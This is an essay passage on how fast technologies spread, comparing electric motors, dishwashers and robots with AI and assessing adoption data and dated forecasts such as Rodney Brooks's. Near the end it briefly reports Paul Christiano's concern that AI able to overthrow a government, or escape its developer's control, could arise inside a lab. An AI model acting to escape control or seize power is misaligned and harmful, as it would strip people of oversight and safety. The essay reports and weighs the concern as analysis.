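The labor market changed along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and American law restricted it afterwards. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think that higher wages and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the surge came from the motors.

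Other countries also electrified faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Japanese factories, using borrowed technology, had moved further towards electric power than American ones by 1930. The change took four decades in the United States, which had to work out the new kind of factory for itself, while later adopters could copy it.

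The comparison also depends on how much users must change their surroundings to accommodate a machine. A Roomba works in an existing living room once someone has picked up loose items from the floor. A household humanoid that could use ordinary stairs, cupboards and taps would also require few changes to the home, whereas one that needed wider doors and special crockery would be more like the electric motor.

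### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes time away from its usual work. In 2021 the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described the resulting pattern as a *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity dips after a firm adopts a major new technology, then rises above its old level. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises their theory as saying that the technology needs investments in skills and new processes that official statistics measure badly.

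Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its processes. The firm pays all 100, but only 90 make anything it can sell, so measured productivity falls by about 10 percent. The new process is a valuable asset, but it does not appear in the figures. When the 10 return to ordinary work and the new process takes effect, output rises without a matching increase in measured inputs.

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were at first less productive, by 1.33 percent for a typical difference in use (one standard deviation). A second method, designed to separate AI's effect from other differences between plants, gave a loss of about 44 percent. That figure applies only to plants that nearly did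 not adopt AI, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it representative.

Early adopters that survived tended to grow faster afterward. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Older plants did worse, and about half of their productivity loss was linked to dropping management practices that had worked before.

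These results support the shape of the J-curve but suggest that its initial dip reflects real disruption, not just poor measurement. Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods in stock. The study cannot show where the curve turns upwards, because it lacks the exact year each plant adopted AI and its performance data end in 2022.

Other recent evidence is weaker. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports a J-curve in American banks, whose relative returns worsened before they adopted generative AI and then jumped in the quarter of adoption. But it dates adoption from a bank's first mention of the technology in its regulatory filings. A bank could have been using AI for months by then, or mentioned it only because it had good news to report.

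*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers large American companies from 2016 to 2025, finds that those using AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. This could be because the companies are still near the bottom of the J-curve, or because AI has done little for them. Unless supporters of the J-curve say in advance when the upturn should come, they can use it to explain away almost any disappointing result.

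### Old equipment, regulation and lawsuits

The owner of a working machine compares its running costs with the full cost of buying and running a new one. If the old machine costs $1,000 a year to run, and a new one would cost $600 a year to run plus $500 a year to buy, the owner keeps the old one. A newcomer who would have to buy either machine might pay $1,300 a year for the old type and $1,100 for the new, and would choose the new.

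Electricity spread slowly through American factories before the 1920s. David and Wright blame this largely on older plants that still worked well enough not to be worth replacing. In the 1960s, some plants were still using electric motors to turn long overhead shafts, according to Devine.

Regulation can hold a technology back or help it spread. Town and city governments regulated early American power companies. Political changes later let the companies largely escape local control and build regional networks under state regulation, which attracted investors. According to David and Wright, factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when these utilities' prices fell substantially. Larger power stations were also becoming more efficient, so the change in regulation was only partly responsible.

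**Liability**, the risk of having to pay for harm a product causes, can keep even a proven machine off the market. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aeroplanes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna then built a new factory and resumed production in 1996. Sales had collapsed before 1986 partly for other reasons, and never returned to their late-1970s levels, so liability was only one of the causes.

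### Telling the causes apart

When few people use a machine, its makers may blame the price or regulators, while sceptics say it does not work well enough. Each explanation implies a different pattern of who uses the machine and when.

| Suspected cause | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Buyers with the most work to save already use the machine, and others follow when the same machine gets cheaper | Hotels bought Cochrane's dishwashers decades before most homes had one |
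| A good existing alternative | People adopt the machine where the alternative is expensive and ignore it where it is cheap | In 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users but not for large factories |
| Missing complementary investment | The same machine pays in reorganised workplaces but not in unchanged ones | Electric motors brought larger gains in factories with new layouts |
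| Old equipment | New sites choose the machine, while existing owners wait until their equipment wears out | Japanese workshops that had never used steam went straight to electric motors |
| Regulation | Use rises soon after a rule changes, or differs sharply across a legal border | Gas turbines spread in Europe after rules against them ended |
| Liability | Makers withdraw a working product, or return when the law limits claims | Cessna's small aeroplanes |
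| Missing capability | People who get the machine free, with permission and help to use it, still give up or need a person to run it | Tau's robots need a pilot to make a bed |

These tests work best when only one thing changes, which is unusual. In *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, Nelles, Salihu and colleagues conclude from nine historical cases that a decision to adopt rarely depends on a single barrier. They also distinguish the price of a technology from what it costs a business to integrate it.

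People's stated reasons for not adopting a technology can be ambiguous. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that cost and a lack of suitable uses were prominent barriers to AI in a survey of about 28,500 American factories. A manager who sees no suitable use may mean that AI cannot do the work, or that it can but would cost too much.

Price and capability are particularly hard to separate because a more capable robot saves more hours and is therefore worth more. In the break-even example, a robot that saved only two hours a week would have to cost $7,900 or less. If it cost $20,000, an owner could reasonably call it either too expensive or not capable enough.

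A planned Chinese trial would lend 100 humanoid robots to households for free, which is one way to test whether price limits their use. If families still use the robots for daily chores after several months, without help from staff, then price is probably a major obstacle for everyone else. If the robots mostly stand idle, cutting the price would do little to increase their use.

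## Does the historical lag apply to AI that can do general tasks?

Electric motors took about 36 years to supply half of the power in American factories, and dishwashers took about a century after a public demonstration to reach half of American homes. Some researchers expect AI that can do general tasks to take decades to spread too. Others think it could spread within a few years, because it could do much of the work that slowed the adoption of earlier machines.

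The argument for a long lag runs as follows:

1. Major technologies took decades to spread after they worked.
2. They took that long because early versions were unreliable, because they cost too much, and because people had to reorganise their work around them.
3. Those causes also apply to AI that can do general tasks.
4. Its widespread use will therefore come decades after the capability.

### Long delays and their causes

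Many technologies take decades to spread, but not all do. The median technology in Gross and colleagues' sample took 32 years to get from a prototype to a fifth of its peak use, whereas the Automat reached several German cities within two years of its first opening.

AI's progress can look fast or slow depending on the starting date. It has taken more than sixty years to get this far if we count from the neural networks of 1960, but only four if we count from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with technologies from electricity to the internet and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most of them. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. That comparison starts with products people could already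 use, so it leaves out the earlier research.

Unreliability, cost and the need to reorganise work explain much of the historical delay, but good existing alternatives, old equipment and the risk of lawsuits mattered too. Technologies that met few of these obstacles at first, such as the Automat and 4G, spread fast. This supports the claim that the obstacles caused the delay, but it also makes the average lag a poor forecast for a technology that faces different ones. The argument that general AI will spread with a similar lag therefore depends mostly on whether it would face the same obstacles.

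### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that it would. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy as those did, but over decades. In their account, a new method has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limit:

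1. Researchers invent the method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products.
3. People decide to use the products and learn how.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to make good use of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better models do little to speed up the last two stages. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

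Their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI progress stalling. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they told readers not to treat this as a reason to agree with them, or a breakthrough the next day as a reason to disagree. That is consistent, but it means that news about what models can do cannot test their view. Testing it requires evidence about how people use AI, which takes years to collect.

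A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that "deployment is not diffusion." Diffusion depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

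They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that figure for free users and 7 percent for Plus subscribers. Both shares rose sharply after GPT-5 began switching to the thinking mode automatically. Many subscribers had apparently not been using a more capable model they had already paid for, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain the low use.

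Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more weight to one exception, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide, they argued that obstacles outside AI would remain even then, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) includes the exception in the thesis, which is that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement.

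Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They write that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They treat this as a problem to work on, and ask what stops researchers from doing more of the testing by computer.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to inferring a slow future from slow early adoption, because a technology that can help people adopt it might start slowly and then speed up much more than electricity did.

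### Reasons it could spread faster

AI that runs as software can use equipment people already own. The economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that this is probably one reason generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, caught on so quickly. Computers were once big and expensive, and somebody had to build the internet. Personal computers and the internet were already in place when ChatGPT arrived, so a household that wants a chatbot only has to open a web page.

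But access does not produce equal use. Appel and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that use of its model Claude per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Some of this gap must come from differences in internet access, and some Nigerians may prefer other chatbots. Still, rich countries have adopted first, as they did with earlier technologies, even though the software does not need to be shipped.

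AI might also help businesses work out how to use it well, which took American factories four decades with electric motors. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could speed up its own diffusion by doing what skilled workers did in the past, when they figured out how to use a new technology in a new setting.

Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of Claude depend on giving it the right background information, which may require some firms to modernise their data and reorganise first. A capable AI could read through a company's files and do much of this work itself, but it would still lack information that nobody had written down, and someone would have to give it access to systems such as payroll. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they worked with farmers on personalised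 advice about pesticides.

The boldest argument that AI will spread quickly treats it as a worker instead of a tool. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy about the "march of nines", quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes notes that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and argues that truly general AI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks a firm could take on such an AI more easily than a person, because it could read all of the firm's messages and documents in minutes and learn from its other copies. He adds that hiring a person is a gamble, whereas a firm could start another copy of an AI it had already vetted.

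The comparison with immigrants suggests that firms could use AI without first redesigning themselves, because managers already know how to explain a job to a newcomer and check the work. But immigrants don't always fit in immediately. A foreign doctor usually has to requalify before treating patients, and an AI doctor would probably face at least as much scrutiny. A person can also hold a licence and answer in court for a mistake, and most countries have no equivalent arrangement for software.

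Some of this dispute is about what "capability" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement between AI forecasts arises because some people are forecasting technical capability, others deployment and others a transformed society. The same ambiguity affects the four-step argument. If an AI has "the capability" once it has done a job in a demonstration, the lag still includes the time it takes to make it reliable and cheap. If it has the capability only when it does the whole job as reliably as a person and for less money, unreliability and cost can no longer cause delay.

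| Cause of delay | AI that does many tasks but fails at some | AI that does a whole office job as well as a person, for less |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Somebody has to check its work | No worse than with an employee |
| Cost | Cheap to run, but checking and integration add to the bill | Below a person's wage, by definition |
| Reorganisation | Managers have to divide each job between people and AI | AI can take over an existing job, and redesign can wait |
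| Law and liability | A person signs off the work | Somebody still has to be responsible |

Price and plumbing account for part of the long delay before dishwashers became common, so a forecaster cannot apply the full delay to AI.

### Slow diffusion or missing capability

Patel thinks the AI on sale is nowhere near the right-hand column, and that this explains why firms have been slow to use it. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that stodgy managers were not the reason America's largest companies were holding back. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten.

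Patel thought the main thing the models lacked was the ability to learn on the job. A human editor notices many small things over six months and gets better. The models he used could pick up his preferences within a session but lost them when it ended. He compared this to a music school where a student who makes one mistake on the saxophone has to leave, and the next student gets written notes about what went wrong. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

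By December 2025 Patel was calling the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack the abilities most work requires. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses what makes people useful, which is that a laboratory can give them another small task without setting up a special training programme. Building a programme for every such task in every laboratory would never be worth the money.

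Part of his evidence that capability is the problem is how little companies spend on AI. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, so he thinks companies would spend trillions on AI if it could really do those workers' jobs, but they spend far less. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect low spending if AI were capable and firms were slow to change, so low spending can't show which explanation is right.

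Appel and colleagues provide a better test. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the most common tasks tend to cost more than the rarer ones. These customers seem to care more about what the model can do and what the work is worth than about price. This supports Patel's emphasis on capability, although the sample leaves out any business that found the price too high to start. The study's finding about background information partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Missing capability and slow organisations probably both hold AI back, in proportions that vary from job to job.

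In November 2026 Patel changed his forecast. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one of OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar award.

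Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because researchers can measure whether an idea worked. He expects AI to make as much progress in one year as it made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful. They see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones, and report that when AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

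In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still attributes slow adoption to the models' poor ability to learn, which he says limits their usefulness at work: GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't be his video editor. He has brought forward his forecast for when models will learn well, but his new argument is mostly about that date and gives little new evidence about how long widespread use would take afterwards.

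### Trying AI, using it regularly and reorganising work

By late 2026 there were figures to support almost any view of how fast AI was spreading, because they measured different kinds of use. Someone who has asked a chatbot for a recipe has *tried* AI. *Regular use* means that AI is part of a person's daily or weekly routine. *Reorganised work* means that people have changed who does what because of AI. Factories went through similar stages with electric motors.

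More than a billion people, at least one in nine worldwide, now use AI. The American figures below come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and from Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The profit figure comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, and the share of code comes from an Anthropic securities filing reported by Infobae (2026).

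| Measure | Latest figure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI, worldwide | More than a billion | Trying |
| US employees who use it at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Trying |
| US employees who use it at work daily | 16% | Regular use |
| US businesses that use it | About 25% | Some use somewhere in the firm |
| Companies in McKinsey's survey that report any effect on operating profit | 37%, unchanged | A financial result, of any size |
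| Anthropic's code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | Reorganised work at one company |

Half of American employees now use AI at least a few times a year, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The share was 20 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025, according to earlier Gallup figures that Appel and colleagues cite. The microwave oven took about three decades from launch to reach half of American homes. But only about one employee in six uses AI every day, and a machine used only a few times a year would hardly count as part of ordinary life.

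Hours of use are a stricter measure of adoption than the number of users. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Among workers in that age group, 27 percent had used it for work in the previous week, and 10 percent used it every workday. Yet AI assisted only 1 to 7 percent of all working hours. Reported time savings came to 1.4 percent of total hours, or about 34 minutes per 40-hour week averaged across all workers. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite earlier estimates that show the same contrast, in which 40 percent of adults used AI but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it.

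The business figures are harder to compare. The share of companies in McKinsey's survey that report an effect on profit is higher than the share of all American businesses that use AI, so McKinsey must be surveying a different mix of firms. Surveys of workers and firms can also give different results for the same workplace. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that people may not count AI built into tools such as autocomplete, while firm surveys record what company leaders report. Those leaders may not know that many of their employees use chatbots to write emails.

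AI use also varies within a profession. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel says people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That seems right for much everyday use, but not for Anthropic's programmers, who increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing each line themselves.

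Anthropic is far from a typical employer, because its staff know the technology unusually well, its product is software, and a programmer can test code by running it. But its example shows that an organisation can reorganise a central part of its work around AI within a few years when those conditions hold. Census figures fit this pattern, with more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms using AI, compared with a quarter of businesses overall.

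### Office work and physical work

The case for a short lag is much stronger for office work. Most of it already happens on computers, so a firm could use an AI without buying new machines. Running another copy of the AI takes computing power but no new factory. New firms could build their work around AI from the start, and established firms would then have to compete with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that AI may speed up steps in office work that were not causing delays. If a lawyer drafts a document in ten minutes and then waits four months for a hearing, faster drafting hardly shortens the case. They think competition can also use up the gains, as when lawyers on both sides use AI to produce more arguments. AI could then be in widespread use for years without producing the economic change people expect.

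History is only weak evidence that AI able to do whole office jobs would take decades to spread. Reliability and price would no longer be obstacles, and the AI could help employers reorganise their work. The best reason to expect a long delay is the law, especially in professions such as medicine, where a licensed person has to take responsibility. Such rules could greatly slow adoption in some occupations without slowing it in most.

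Physical work needs machines as well as software. Patel argues that robotics is fundamentally a software problem, because people can learn to do useful work by operating existing robots with very little training. Tau's cleaning robots, which make beds under a pilot's control, support this. If an AI could learn as quickly as one of those pilots, it could make existing robots much more useful, but somebody would still have to build enough of them.

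A calculation shows how much the speed of manufacturing matters. The United States has about 132 million homes, so half of them would need 66 million robots. Suppose that manufacturers start by making 10,000 a year, the capacity 1X says it has, and that no robot wears out.

| Growth in yearly output | Time to build 66 million robots |
|---|---|
| 50 percent a year | 20 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years |
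| Doubling every six months | 7 years |

Some researchers think that AI could push growth towards the bottom row or beyond. *The Industrial Explosion* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2025) describes a process in which AI first directs human workers and later runs factories where robots build more robots. Each new robot would then help build the next ones. AI could also improve the designs so that each robot needs fewer parts or less time to assemble.

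Growth that fast has happened from a small base. Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every six months between May 2023 and February 2026. But Waymo could buy cars from an established industry, while makers of household robots would need new supplies of motors, sensors and hands. By the end of the fastest scenario, factories would be making more than 80 million robots a year. That could require new mines and power stations, which can take years to build. Robots would also have to work safely around children and pets, which requires testing in real homes.

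People who expect rapid AI progress can still expect a delay between a working robot and its widespread use. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from November 2026, Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, expects superintelligence in 2027. An AI that was better than every human expert might find new ways to build robots, so historical growth rates would be a poor guide to what followed. Without such an AI, a lag of one or two decades between a capable household robot and its widespread use seems quite plausible.

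### Effects that come before widespread use

Some technologies change the world while hardly anyone is using them. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, more than a decade before it had commercial nuclear power. Judging when fission would matter by the spread of power stations would have given a date that was too late.

Discoveries made by AI can also matter even if few people use AI. A proof has to be found only once, and then any mathematician can build on it. If an AI in one laboratory designed a better battery, drivers would have to wait for factories to make it, but they would not have to use AI themselves.

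AI research may be the most important case, since a few thousand people at a handful of companies do much of the leading work, and they can adopt AI without the average business changing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Patel, it concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Over a single summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most heavily increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day.

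Some of the gravest risks could also start inside an AI developer. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI do what people intend, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a November 2026 interview with Patel, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would struggle to match or control. He also fears that another country could steal such a system, and wants AI companies to pause work on better training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets.

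Christiano's one-in-three estimate is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. The lags of past technologies can neither confirm nor refute it, because they measure how long buyers took to adopt a machine, and the danger he describes does not depend on buyers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But a company that lets a model run its experiments and write its code has deployed it, even if nobody outside can use it. Such a company skips most of the long chain of products, customers and institutions that they expect to slow AI down. Narayanan also argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right about that and Christiano could be right about the danger, because employers have to adopt AI before it can replace their staff, while a developer can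 lose control of a model it has never released.

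## How to state and check a forecast of deployment

In 2015 the market research firm Juniper Research forecast that more than one in ten American households would own a "consumer robot" by 2020. Siegel (2015) asked in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households* what these robots would do. About 14 percent of Americans had a robot vacuum by around 2021, so the forecast was roughly right if a vacuum counts as a consumer robot, but wrong if the term meant a robot that does housework in general.

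Juniper gave a share, a country and a date, but no clear task. A forecast that people can check needs all four. It also has to specify whether it is about what machines can do or what people use, because confusing the two can make the date wrong by decades.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about *full automation of labour*, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

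| Question | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

Both 2047 and 2116 are forecasts of feasibility, because Grace and colleagues gave the same instruction with both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The 69 years between the dates are therefore not an estimate of the lag between a capable machine and its use. Sarma and colleagues suggest otherwise when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

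Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. They suspect that much of the gap comes from how they framed the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a specific job such as surgery could easily make full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption, in which case an unknown part of the gap reflects beliefs about deployment.

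The gap appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers who answered the same pair of questions in 2016 put high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

Even with a single definition, the form of the question can change the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance of an event would reach a given level, such as 50 percent, and the other half for the chance of the event within a given number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

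### Surveys since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system still qualifies if it costs up to five times as much as a person.

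The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The earlier survey's date of 2047 was for a different event. The 2026 definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which should make the date earlier, but it also requires a product on sale, which should make it later.

The experts' date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. An overall chance of 50 percent therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Experts gave 2065 as the date for a conditional chance of 75 percent, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but leaving out the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they were.

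In an earlier wave of the same project, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report first presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. This changed the forecast's meaning, because someone who is sure that 23 percent of a panel will choose an answer is also sure that most of the panel will not. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

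Forecasts about housework tend to concern feasibility too. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that experts expected 39 percent of the time spent on domestic tasks to be automatable within ten years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 percent chance to a 2030 scenario that includes robots able to do nearly all household tasks faster than people. A few robots in a laboratory could satisfy that part of the scenario, and by the same standard washing dishes was automatable in 1893.

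A forecast about driverless taxis is a better model. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the institute's experts expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. The task, share, country and date are clear. People can also check progress before the deadline, since a 74-fold increase in six years means doubling about once a year. Waymo's Californian rides grew by only 50 percent in the year to September 2026, which is too slow, although the company was also expanding into other states.

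### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050. In the list, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050.

To choose a date, Brooks first asks how far a technology has already come. If nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, he assumes it is a very long way off. If it exists only as a prototype, he thinks it is still distant. If people already use versions of it at scale, the next step may come fairly soon. Brooks (2017) applied this test to a forecast that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He found no robots doing that work and no realistic demonstrations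 of it.

Brooks treats adoption as a further source of delay. By 1996, engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In 2014, 99 percent of traffic still used the old system. Brooks admits that his method would have predicted universal use of IPv6 by about 2010.

For some robots he gave separate dates for a demonstration and a product. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, no earlier than 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The 2035 date is for when people could buy an affordable robot, and he made no prediction about when most homes would have one.

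| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | What has happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but he had expected faster growth |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo in 15 metropolitan areas | Probably right |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | NET 2032 | A similar service in San Francisco by 2024 | Too slow, unless remote help disqualifies it |
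| AI's next big thing "beyond deep learning" | 2023–2027 | Large language models, 2023 | Right about the date, generous about the wording |
| Conversational agent with long-term context on sale | 2025 | Not achieved, in his view | Too optimistic |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | None by January 2026, in his view | Right by his test |

Brooks's forecasts were much closer to what happened than the car industry's. In his January 2026 scorecard, he reviews twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and he judges that none came true.

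His most debatable verdict concerns driverless taxis. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. But he put the prediction in a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking it wrong, because people sometimes help the cars remotely. He has a point, since people in 2018 generally took "driverless" to mean that the car needed no human help, and Waymo does not always stop where he asks.

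In July 2026, however, Brooks agreed to count services with remote operators when judging his 50-city prediction, which made it easier to disprove. If he applied the same rule to the San Francisco service, his date of 2032 would be about eight years too late.

Brooks also declared the 50-city prediction correct about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in a year. By October it was in 15 metropolitan areas, so it needed little more than a threefold increase to reach 50. One area can also contain several of the 100 biggest cities, as the San Francisco Bay Area does with San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland. Brooks will probably still be right.

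Some of his other decisions depend on conditions that were not in the original wording. He does not count small four-legged robots as home robots because he considers them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful in a home, but his 2018 prediction was only about getting around the house. Large language models are an odd example of something beyond deep learning, since they are deep neural networks.

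A larger problem is that a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early. If the event never happens, the prediction stays correct. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark both as "not wrong" when those years arrive. A list made up mostly of such predictions rewards pessimism. Forecasters can fix this by also giving a latest date, as Brooks sometimes does, or by giving a probability for each of several years.

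His newest predictions, which run to 2036, are harder to score. One is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, although he adds that it may improve markedly. Two people could watch the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right. His prediction about self-driving cars is more useful because it can be checked against a number, the rate at which people have to intervene.

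### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics can also conclude too soon that they were right. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described doubters as validated after the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Less than three years later, Waymo was providing about 51,000 rides a day in California.

Brooks says he did not foresee how much launches of one physical machine, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, would grow, though he had made no forecast for it. The rocket had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* reports that in January 2023 he suggested that large language models might find a niche and that their novelty would wear off, but more than a billion people now use AI.

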